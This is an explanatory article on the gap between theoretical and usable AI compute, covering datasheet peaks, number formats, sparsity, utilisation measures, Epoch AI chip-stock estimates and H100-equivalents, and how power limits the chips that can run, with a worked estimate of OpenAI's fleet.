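# Theoretical and usable AI compute: how peak chip throughput shrinks under limits of power, buildings, money and utilisation

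## What theoretical and usable compute mean

In AI, "compute" means both processing power and the amount of calculation it performs. To estimate how much compute the world has, analysts usually count AI chips and multiply by the speed listed on their datasheets. The result is theoretical compute, an upper limit that real chips fall well short of. Some chips sit in crates because their building has no electricity yet, and others are never ordered because nobody can pay for them. Even a chip that has power, housing and work does far fewer operations in a year than its datasheet would allow. Usable compute is what remains after subtracting these losses.

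An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that gives up generality for speed at one kind of calculation. A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and running it consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. Many AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used to draw images. Google designs its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Nvidia's H100, a GPU that the field uses as a yardstick, shows how specialised these chips are. Each of its processor blocks can complete 4,096 operations per clock cycle in its matrix units but only 256 in its ordinary arithmetic units, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia (2026).

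Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. People often confuse the total with the rate, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either. Counts can also differ because AI chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on compute in AI forecasting, notes that some people count this step as one operation and others as two. Pedersen and colleagues count two, so multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK FLOP.

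AI chips are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters by running the model on enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers for users. Both consist largely of matrix multiplication, but they place quite different demands on a chip.

### One chip for one year

Theoretical compute follows from a short formula:

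Theoretical compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds in the period

For usable compute, the number of chips shrinks to those that have power, housing and funding, and one more factor appears:

Usable compute = number of chips that can run × peak FLOP/s × seconds in the period × utilisation

A single H100 shows the sizes involved. Nvidia lists it at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The footnote on Nvidia's datasheet explains that this rate assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for models with zeros in a set pattern, and that the rate without it is half as high. The ordinary, "dense" peak is therefore 989 trillion. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so:

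989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 31,536,000 s ≈ 3.1 × 10²² FLOP

At 40% utilisation the same chip delivers about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The 40% is a round figure for a training job that is running well. The usual measure for a single job is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the operations per second that the model's mathematics requires, divided by the peak FLOP/s of the chips running it. Pedersen and colleagues regard 35–50% as healthy, though they found an average of about 20% on Nvidia's own internal clusters. Applying the 40% to a whole year also assumes that the chip is never idle. If it stood idle for three months and ran at 40% for the other nine, it would deliver about 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 30% of its ceiling. That 30% is its fleet utilisation, which counts idle hours. It is easy to confuse with MFU because both are percentages of the same peak.

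### From the factory to a useful operation

A chip has to pass through several steps to contribute to usable compute, and some capacity is lost at each one. Someone has to make the chip, sell it, install it and connect it to power. A scheduler then has to assign it to a job, the job has to be running, and the chip has to be doing arithmetic that the model needs.

Between manufacture and sale, some chips fail tests or sit in inventory. Most public counts include chips only once they are sold. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents that vendors have "sold or delivered". A delivered chip may still wait for its server, its network cables or a finished building. The time between its sale and first productive use is its deployment lag. Old chips leave the stock as they fail or their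 owners replace them.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling, so a completed data hall full of them can sit idle because its grid connection is late or too small.

The rest of the chain concerns chips that are switched on. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful breakdown of this part, developed for Google's TPUs. It calls its three measures "goodput", meaning the useful part of a system's output.

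Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once. A large training job cannot start until it has all its chips, so those already set aside for it sit idle until the rest come free. The free chips must also be in the right arrangement on the network. Operators may leave some machines idle on purpose to have room for an urgent job.

Runtime goodput is the share of that allocated time in which the job makes progress that lasts. Starting up, loading and compiling the program, and feeding it data can all reduce it, as do failures. A long training job periodically saves its state in files called checkpoints and resumes from the last one after a crash. Wongpanich and colleagues count the work done since that checkpoint as lost, even though the chips were busy throughout.

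Program goodput compares the time the model's mathematics would take at peak speed with the time it actually takes. Chips lose time because data arrives from memory or other chips more slowly than the arithmetic units could use it. A smaller loss comes from clock speed. The datasheet peak assumes the chip's highest clock speed, but Pedersen and colleagues saw the clock swing by hundreds of megahertz several times a second as the chip regulated its power and heat. They also measured a small loss from unnecessary arithmetic. Chips process matrices in tiles of fixed size and fill the gaps with zeros, which added 2–3% to the arithmetic on average for large matrices of convenient dimensions.

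Google's overall figure is the product of the three goodputs. Multiplying them doesn't subtract any loss twice, because the numerator of each fraction is the denominator of the next. Allocated chip-time, for example, is the numerator of the first and the denominator of the second. Percentages from different sources rarely fit together this way, and multiplying them anyway is a common way to get a figure that is too low.

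### Limits and losses

Power and buildings limit how many chips can run, and money limits how many anyone buys. Low utilisation reduces the work each running chip does, without changing either number.

A company that wants 100,000 chips but can pay for only 90,000 and power only 80,000 will run 80,000. Only the tightest limit, called the binding constraint, counts. Multiplying the two shortfalls would give 72,000, which is too low because the 10,000 chips the company never bought need no power. Utilisation applies to every chip that runs, whichever constraint is binding. At 40% utilisation, the 80,000 chips do the work of 32,000 running at peak throughput.

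*Supply Capacity Model* (2026), a forecast to 2040 from an automated analysis pipeline, uses this structure. It calculates four chip counts: the installed stock, and the numbers that power, data-center space and capital spending would each support. It then multiplies the smallest count by peak chip speed, the number of seconds in the period and utilisation.

The reductions an estimate still needs depend on the stage at which it counts chips. Epoch AI's tally counts chips that have already been sold, so it needs no further deduction for lack of money. A forecast of what factories could produce in 2030 may need one, because buyers may not be able to afford all those chips.

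### The precedent in supercomputing

Supercomputing has distinguished theoretical from measured speed for decades. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year since 1993. For each machine, it publishes the theoretical peak speed, Rpeak, and the measured speed that determines its rank, Rmax. Rmax is the best speed the machine has reached on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large, dense system of linear equations.

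TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the theoretical peak as a "paper computation" that multiplies operations per clock cycle by cycles per second. An Intel Itanium 2 that could complete 4 operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second had a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s, regardless of how fast any program ran on it. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance*, a slide from the software library that hosts the Linpack code, defines the peak as the fastest a machine can run "without software or data".

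The speeds in the table come from TOP500's *June 2026* list and are in petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for 64-bit numbers. They are still current, since TOP500 (2026) announced in November that the top ten had not changed.

| Rank | Machine | Rpeak | Rmax | Rmax as share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine (China) | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% |
| 2 | El Capitan (United States) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% |
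| 4 | Aurora (United States) | 1,980 | 1,012 | 51% |
| 7 | Eagle (Microsoft, built on H100s) | 847 | 561 | 66% |

El Capitan ranks second on the list, but its datasheet peak is higher than the first-placed system's.

Linpack is also a flattering test. Entrants may choose the problem size and the software that suit their machine best, and dense matrix arithmetic is what such machines do well. TOP500 publishes results for a second benchmark, HPCG, which moves much more data for each operation. On HPCG, LineShine manages 22 petaFLOP/s, or 0.8% of its peak. The same machine on the same day could truthfully have a utilisation of 80% or of less than 1%. So a utilisation figure describes a machine together with a task, and quoting one without naming the task tells a reader very little. (The percentages are a bit soft in any case. TOP500 calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock speed, and advises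 allowing for faster "turbo" speeds where they apply.)

The Linpack precedent covers only the performance lost when an installed machine runs. By the time an owner submits a result, the machine already has a building and a power supply, so the gap between Rpeak and Rmax doesn't include undelivered or unpowered chips. For AI chips worldwide, those earlier losses also count, and there is no common benchmark run to measure the loss in operation.

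### Why the difference matters to forecasters

People who forecast AI progress care about compute because it is one of the main inputs to better models and determines how widely people can use them. *Transformative AI and Compute* advises adjusting hardware figures for utilisation, because ten GPUs of 10 trillion FLOP/s each deliver less than 100 trillion FLOP/s in practice. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, treats the production, distribution and usage of compute as separate questions.

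The number of chips needed to finish a training run in a given time is inversely proportional to utilisation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 3,200 H100s for a year at their full dense speed, about 8,000 at 40% utilisation and about 16,000 at 20%. Utilisation also limits the output of the world's whole stock. *Supply Capacity Model* puts that stock at 3.18 million H100-equivalents for 2024, with a usable output of 3.97 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 3.1 × 10²² FLOP per chip over a year, the ceiling would be about 9.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the forecast's usable output is 40% of that. Assuming 20% instead would halve the compute available for AI training and use, with the same number of chips.

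In inference, the amount of text that a set of chips can produce depends heavily on the length of the requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the roughly 3.4 million GPUs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all served one large open model, Kimi K2.6. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the estimate is 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input and the same output, it is 500 million, one-fortieth as many, although the number of chips and their peak speed are the same.

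Much of this range reflects extra work rather than wasted capacity. The long request has sixteen times as much input to process for the same output, and relating each token to all the earlier ones takes more computation as the length grows. The rest of the range arises because models process input and output differently. A model reads its input all at once, at a rate limited by the speed of the arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and for every step the chips must fetch the model's parameters, some 500 gigabytes here, from memory again. Memory speed limits this stage, and many of the arithmetic units sit idle unless the software uses them to process the input of other requests. Epoch AI's estimate assumes that it does. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of model, as Epoch AI stresses, so the forty-fold ratio is more informative than either total.

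Peak speed can mislead about the growth of usable compute as well as its level. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines Epoch AI's chip sales data with an index of inference performance. By that measure, capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

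## Calculating the theoretical ceiling

The ceiling for the world's AI chips depends on the same three factors as the ceiling for a single H100, but each is harder to estimate. Peak speed varies with the number format and with whether the chipmaker counts operations that the chip skips. Nobody publishes the number of AI chips in the world, so analysts infer it, mostly from company revenue. The stock has also grown so fast that most of the chips at the end of a year were added during that year.

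### Where a datasheet peak comes from

A chip's peak speed is itself a product:

Peak FLOP/s = processor blocks × FLOP per block per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

The H100 has 132 processor blocks, and the matrix units in each block can complete 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's figure of 989 trillion then implies a clock speed of 1.83 billion cycles per second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10⁹ ≈ 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s

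Like a supercomputer's Rpeak, this number assumes that every unit is busy on every cycle.

The 4,096 operations consist of 2,048 multiplications and 2,048 additions, since each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many small products. Chipmakers usually count each multiply-add as two operations, and Epoch AI does the same in *Estimation* so that its compute figures for AI models match chipmakers' performance figures. Any convention would work if everyone used it, but someone who counts a model's work in multiply-adds and then divides by a datasheet peak will get half the true utilisation.

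Analysts also use datasheet peaks to work out the size of a training run when its developer has published only the hardware and the time. OpenAI trained an image model called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an older Nvidia GPU with a 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, so the ceiling for that run is:

2,500 days × 86,400 s × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s = 2.7 × 10²² FLOP

Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation and arrives at 8.1 × 10²¹. It also assumes a 16-bit number format, because OpenAI's announcement did not specify one.

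### Number formats

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but the circuits that multiply them are smaller and there is less data to move. Halving the bits usually doubles the peak. The H100 goes from 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits to 1,979 trillion at 8. Nvidia's newer B200 reaches 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip specifications and benchmarks. (Some 8-bit formats hold whole numbers, so strictly speaking their operations are not floating-point ones. Analysts mostly ignore the difference.)

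A chip therefore has several peaks, and an estimate should use the one that matches the work, though this isn't always possible. MedBERT's developers, for example, did not report which number format they used to build the medical language model, or whether they used the chip's matrix units. Epoch AI reckons that these missing details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Moving to a smaller format also speeds up real work by less than the datasheet suggests. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose 4-bit peak is at least four times their 16-bit peak. In 16 bits, each GPU processed 18,800 tokens per second. Nvidia's 4-bit software raised that to 27,600, and Hu's fastest version reached 37,900, about twice the 16-bit speed. Training in 4 bits needs extra steps, such as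 calculating scale factors and packing the numbers, and one part of the model stayed in 16 bits throughout.

Hu gives the utilisation of one 4-bit setup as 86% of the 16-bit peak, which is equivalent to at most 22% of the 4-bit peak.

### Sparse rates

The sparsity shortcut works when at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip skips the multiplications by zero, but Nvidia counts them as if the chip had done them. Few developers of large models arrange their parameters this way, so it makes sense to calculate the ceiling from the dense rate.

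The H100 has these peaks, in trillions of operations per second:

| Number format | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The figure 1,979 is both the H100's dense 8-bit rate and its 16-bit rate with sparsity, which is marked with an asterisk. An article that gives 1,979 as the chip's speed may be correctly quoting the 8-bit rate, or it may be presenting the 16-bit rate as if it were dense.

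Newer products add another step, because Nvidia often quotes speeds for a whole rack. The GB200 NVL72 is a cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia lists it at 360 quadrillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with sparsity. The dense rate for one GPU is therefore:

360 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 72 ÷ 2 = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

That is about 2.5 times the figure for an H100. Without the division by two, it would appear to be five times as high. A B200 bought outside such a rack is rated about 10% lower than one inside it.

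The figure of 72 GPUs per rack also depends on what counts as a GPU. Each Blackwell GPU contains two pieces of silicon, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each piece as a GPU. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the organisation's chip counts, treats this as 3 million GPUs in the ordinary sense. On Huang's count the rack has 144 GPUs, each half as fast, and its total speed is unchanged. Multiplying his 6 million by 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the speed of a two-piece GPU, would mix the two conventions and overstate the computing power of all Blackwell GPUs shipped by a factor of two.

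### Estimating the number of chips

Most chipmakers do not disclose how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's unit sales from the quarterly revenue the company reports for its data-center computing products, which came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits each quarter's revenue among the chip models on sale, mostly using what Nvidia's managers told investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price.

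The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 per GPU, or 5 million at $25,000. Published price estimates cover at least that range, partly because some are for a bare GPU and others for a share of a complete server.

Huang disclosed shipments of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low. Epoch AI doesn't settle on a reason, but suggests, for example, that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. Since a Blackwell GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the missing 460,000 GPUs have the combined speed of more than a million H100s.

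There is less evidence for other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements to investors. It estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's profit. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. It is least sure of its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90% confidence interval is roughly twice the bottom for most of its figures.

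Later corrections also show how uncertain these estimates are. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in March 2026, after a disclosure by Amazon, the organisation cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of Google's computing capacity by 36%, but its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, because it had concluded that Google moved to faster models sooner than previously thought. An analyst can therefore have nearly the right number of chips and still have a compute estimate that is far off.

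The count leaves out gaming GPUs and the chips of some makers, including Meta, Microsoft, Intel, Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these makers probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The count includes chips once they are delivered, which can be some time before anyone switches them on.

### Converting to H100-equivalents

Adding up different chips requires an exchange rate. Epoch AI uses peak dense 8-bit speed:

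H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit rate ÷ 1,979 trillion)

The calculation uses 8 bits because this format is understood to be widely used now for inference and, at the major AI companies, for training. The table uses sales estimates for the first quarter of 2024 from Epoch AI's *AI chip production* chart and its underlying data.

| Chip | Maker | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
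|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 551,000 | 1.00 | 551,000 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 416,000 | 0.20 | 83,000 |
| H20 (for China) | Nvidia | 139,000 | 0.15 | 21,000 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 100,000 | 0.35 | 35,000 |
| MI300X | AMD | 34,000 | 1.32 | 46,000 |

Google bought about three-quarters as many TPU v5e chips as Nvidia sold H100s and H200s, but the TPUs added only 15% as much compute. AMD's MI300Xs added more compute in total than Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, although Huawei sold nearly three times as many chips.

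For most chips, using 8-bit rather than 16-bit performance makes little difference to the comparison with an H100, because the peaks of both chips double together. The choice can matter when public specifications are poor. The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, reportedly performs 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 345 trillion at 16, which makes it worth 0.26 or 0.35 of an H100 respectively. An analyst's estimate of its "total processing performance", which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits, works out at 0.28. Epoch AI uses 0.26 and says that the evidence is uncertain.

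### Old chips

An estimate of the chip stock should exclude chips that have failed or been thrown out, but Epoch AI's total includes every chip sold since its records begin. Those records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the others.

This omission has hardly mattered so far. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years. Its sales data add up to about 280,000 H100e for 2022 and about 1.6 million for 2022 and 2023 together. Epoch AI's research overview, *AI chips*, puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100e. If every chip sold in 2022 had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the world total would have fallen by less than 2%.

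An older Epoch AI data series, which covers only Nvidia, does seem to account for retired chips. Its estimate of the computing power of the Volta generation, which includes the V100, falls by about a quarter during 2023. Volta made up only 2% of the total by the end of 2024 anyway.

Retiring old chips is a minor correction only while sales are growing quickly. If sales levelled off and chips lasted four years, the stock would stop growing after four years, because each year's new chips would only replace the ones being retired, while cumulative sales would keep rising. A forecast that runs into the 2030s therefore needs an explicit assumption about how long chips last, though a count for 2025 can do without one.

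### The latest total and its growth

Epoch AI's published count of more than 15 million H100e dates from January 2026. Its later documentation gives about 20 million for sales through the end of 2025, and Epoch AI attributes more than 10 million of those to 2025.

Total available capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Its more recent figure, from October 2026, is for new capacity, meaning the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter. New capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

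If sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. The 3.3 figure includes the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. It also starts from a base that omits chips sold before 2022, which tends to make early growth look faster than it was. A figure closer to 2.5 seems a better guess for projections from late 2026.

No total for 2026 is available yet, but if sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add more than 25 million H100e to the existing 20 million. The stock would then pass 45 million by the end of the year, compared with the 100 million that Dean forecasts for December 2027. The 45 million is a rough extrapolation, at least as uncertain as the sales estimates it is based on.

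### A year of seconds

The number of seconds in a year is the only factor that doesn't need to be estimated, but people still misuse it. Multiplying a year-end stock by 31,536,000 seconds assumes that all those chips existed on 1 January. If the stock tripled during the year, two-thirds of the chips were added after that date.

The ceiling for a past year should use the average stock over that year. If the stock grows at a steady rate and multiplies by g in a year, then:

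Average stock ÷ year-end stock = (1 − 1/g) ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3.3-fold growth this gives 0.697 ÷ 1.194, or 58%. Using the year-end figure would overstate the year's ceiling by about 70%. At 2.5-fold growth the average is 65% of the year-end stock, and at twofold growth it is 72%. Taking the midpoint between the January and December stocks is a tempting shortcut, but it gives 65% in the 3.3-fold case, which is too high because most of the growth comes late in the year.

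Real sales do not grow smoothly, so the formula needs checking against actual data. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to a stock of 0.28 million H100e at the end of 2022, and 0.40, 0.64, 1.04 and 1.57 million at the ends of the four quarters of 2023. If each quarter's chips arrived evenly over the quarter, the average stock for 2023 was 0.75 million, or 48% of the year-end stock. The formula also gives 48% for the 5.6-fold growth in those figures.

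Whether to make the correction depends on what is being estimated. The average stock is the right basis for estimating how much the world's chips could have computed in 2025. An estimate of how much today's chips could compute in the next 12 months should use the full stock, since all of those chips are available from the first day. This second figure is a run rate, like a company's latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. Forecasts often label a run rate with a calendar year, which makes it easy to mistake for an estimate of what chips could compute during that year.

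### The world's ceiling

With 15 million H100e and the dense 16-bit rate, the world's ceiling is:

15 × 10⁶ × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 31,536,000 s ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year

At 8 bits it is twice that. The table gives the same calculation for both of Epoch AI's totals. Its last column treats each total as a year-end stock that grew 3.3-fold during the year.

| Stock (H100e) | 16-bit run rate (FLOP/year) | 8-bit run rate (FLOP/year) | 16-bit, using the average stock (FLOP) |
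|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 4.7 × 10²⁹ | 9.4 × 10²⁹ | 2.7 × 10²⁹ |
| 20 million | 6.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 3.6 × 10²⁹ |

The choice of format, sparsity and averaging can easily matter more than uncertainty about the number of chips. Multiplying 20 million H100e by the sparse 8-bit rate and a full year gives 2.5 × 10³⁰, nearly seven times the figure at the bottom right of the table. Either number could be published as the theoretical compute of the world's AI chips in 2025.

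The choice of format also affects comparisons between the ceiling and individual models. When Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train a model, it counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, but the same chips can do twice as many 8-bit operations in a year. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore uses half the share of the world's capacity if it is done in 8 bits instead of 16. Dividing an 8-bit run by the 16-bit ceiling would make its share look twice as large as it was.

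### Is a FLOP still a fair unit?

A world total in FLOP assumes that a FLOP on one chip is worth about as much as a FLOP on another. Critics say this is becoming less true. Chips now differ in numerical precision, in how quickly they can fetch data, and in how they connect to one another. Two chips with the same peak throughput may do very different amounts of useful work, and which is faster can depend on model size and request length.

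Epoch AI counts the H200, for example, as exactly one H100e because it has the same arithmetic peak as the H100. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and SemiAnalysis lists its memory speed as 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35. When memory speed limits how fast a model generates text, an H200 could be over 40% faster than an H100. The gap between a chip's H100e rating and its actual speed can be larger for chips such as those from Groq and Cerebras, which keep data in very fast memory on the chip itself.

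Epoch AI agrees that H100e is an "imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". It still uses the unit because the basic purpose of an AI chip is arithmetic, and it considers operations per second the most useful single measure. Dean similarly considers processing performance most directly relevant to training, but also a strong proxy for inference.

Even without FLOP, adding a million TPUs to a million H100s would require a common unit. A conversion rate based on memory speed would rank the H200 more fairly for generating text but less fairly for training. The index of inference performance that Li used accounts for memory and communication between chips, so it is better for estimating how many users a set of chips could serve. But the total depends on which models and requests are chosen for testing. Peak FLOP/s is at least a figure that anyone can look up and get the same answer.

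For now, the objection also matters less to the total than to comparisons between particular chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon. All three companies build their main chips around large matrix units with fast memory beside them. The most unusual designs belong mainly to companies in the remaining 10% or less that Epoch AI doesn't count. If those companies gained a large share of the market, a single total in FLOP would be much less useful to forecasters than it is today.

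## How available power limits the number of chips that can run

The theoretical ceiling includes even chips that sit in storage for lack of power. A site's electricity supply limits how many chips it can run:

Chips that can run = facility power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead × PUE)

Facility power is the most electricity the whole site can draw. The product in brackets is the power each chip requires, including power for the equipment around it and for cooling.

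### From one chip to one gigawatt

The H100's rating of 700 watts (W) leaves out the ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans in its server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which estimates how much compute the largest AI developers use, puts server power at 1,275 W per H100 with these included. Multiplying by an IT overhead factor, for which Epoch AI's median is 1.14, adds the equipment outside the AI servers, mainly network switches and the machines that manage the cluster. This brings IT power to 1,454 W per H100.

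Multiplying the computing equipment's power by power usage effectiveness (PUE) accounts for cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. Epoch AI allows a PUE range of 1.1 to 1.7 when it lacks information about the buildings. At a PUE of 1.4, each H100 requires 2,035 W of facility power, nearly three times the chip's own power rating.

Companies usually report PUE as a yearly average, but the formula requires the ratio at the site's peak. Cooling uses the most power on the hottest days, and the site has to stay within its power supply on those days too. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 at companies with very large fleets, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 elsewhere. Google's yearly average for 2025 was 1.09. Using that average when the peak is 1.2 would overstate the number of chips by 10%.

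Large sites now measure their power in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million American homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). One gigawatt of IT power can run about 690,000 H100s:

10⁹ W ÷ (1,275 W × 1.14) ≈ 690,000

Company announcements often leave out the "IT", and the number of chips depends heavily on what the gigawatt refers to.

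| What the 1 GW refers to | Power per H100 | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips alone | 700 W | 1,430,000 |
| Server power | 1,275 W | 780,000 |
| IT power | 1,454 W | 690,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE of 1.2 | 1,744 W | 570,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE of 1.4 | 2,035 W | 490,000 |

The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that a data center running on its own gas plant needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable. A gigawatt of gas turbines would then support only 590 to 770 megawatts (MW) of facility power.

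Epoch AI estimates 15.1 GW of IT power for the 96 large AI data centers it tracks, and 19.6 GW of facility power, 1.3 times as much. It also estimates that all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of facility power to run at full power. For that figure, it multiplied each chip's rated power by 2.5, a single factor that covers servers, networking, cooling and everything else.

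### Newer chips get more from the same power

Nvidia's GB200 needs 1,833 W of server power per GPU, 44% more than an H100, so a gigawatt can run fewer of them. But each GPU has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100. One gigawatt of IT power runs about 480,000 GB200 GPUs, which together have the peak speed of 1.2 million H100s.

The table applies Epoch AI's power figures to four chips.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per GW of IT power | H100e per GW of IT power |
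|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,454 W | 690,000 | 0.69 million |
| Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,150,000 | 0.75 million |
| GB300 | 2,216 W | 450,000 | 1.14 million |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 480,000 | 1.21 million |

The GB200 delivers about 76% more peak compute per watt than the H100. Most of the gain comes from the chip, which does about 48% more 8-bit operations per watt of its own rated power. The rest comes from lower power overhead in the server. Epoch AI takes the total power of an H100 server to be 1.82 times the rated power of its GPUs, compared with 1.53 times for a GB200 rack.

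The GB300 ranks below the older GB200 here because it draws 6% more power for the same peak 8-bit throughput. Its improvements are in 4-bit speed and memory, which H100e doesn't measure.

Chips differ so much in compute per watt that, among the sites Epoch AI tracks, the one with the most power does not have the most compute. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power, at 1,037 MW, and its Trainium2 chips provide 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis has 9% less power but 36% more compute, at 1.1 million H100e, because it uses Blackwell GPUs.

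An operator that can't get more electricity can still add compute by replacing its chips with more efficient ones. Swapping a gigawatt of H100s for GB200s would add about 520,000 H100e. This gives power-limited companies a reason to retire chips that still work, so forecasters who assume a severe power shortage should probably assume shorter chip lifetimes too.

### Estimating OpenAI's fleet from its power

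OpenAI doesn't publish how many chips it uses, but it has disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into a number of chips by running the power formula many times with randomly drawn inputs. It reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results.

Epoch AI first adjusts the 1,900 MW figure. OpenAI seems to have rounded it to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. Epoch AI also allows for errors in OpenAI's own total, using a factor that ranges from 0.9 to 1.2 and is skewed slightly upward. Another factor allows for the possibility that OpenAI meant facility power, in which case the IT power is smaller. After these adjustments, the median is 1,950 MW of IT power, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

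Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI rented mostly Nvidia GPUs on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling and then stayed in the fleet. It shifts the sales data by half a quarter to two quarters to allow for installation. A longer delay means fewer Blackwells by December 2025, and so less compute from the same power. In the median case, the fleet has about three Hopper GPUs for every two Blackwells.

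Dividing each chip type's share of the power by its IT power per chip, and converting to H100e, gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a rough check, 1,900 MW of IT power would support 1.3 million H100e if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. So not knowing the mix of chips could matter about as much as all the other uncertainties together.

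Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power and 10% that it meant facility power. It favours IT power because technology companies quote it more often, and because the facility reading would imply just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. The second reason is a little circular, since it uses the expected result to choose the interpretation. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending provides better support, because it gives 1.64 million H100e without using the power figure. Odds of 50–50 would still give a noticeably lower median.

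The same method gives 384,000 H100e for the end of 2024. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, while its power grew 3.2-fold. Compute grew faster than power because of the Blackwell chips, so a forecaster who scaled compute in proportion to power would have underestimated its growth.

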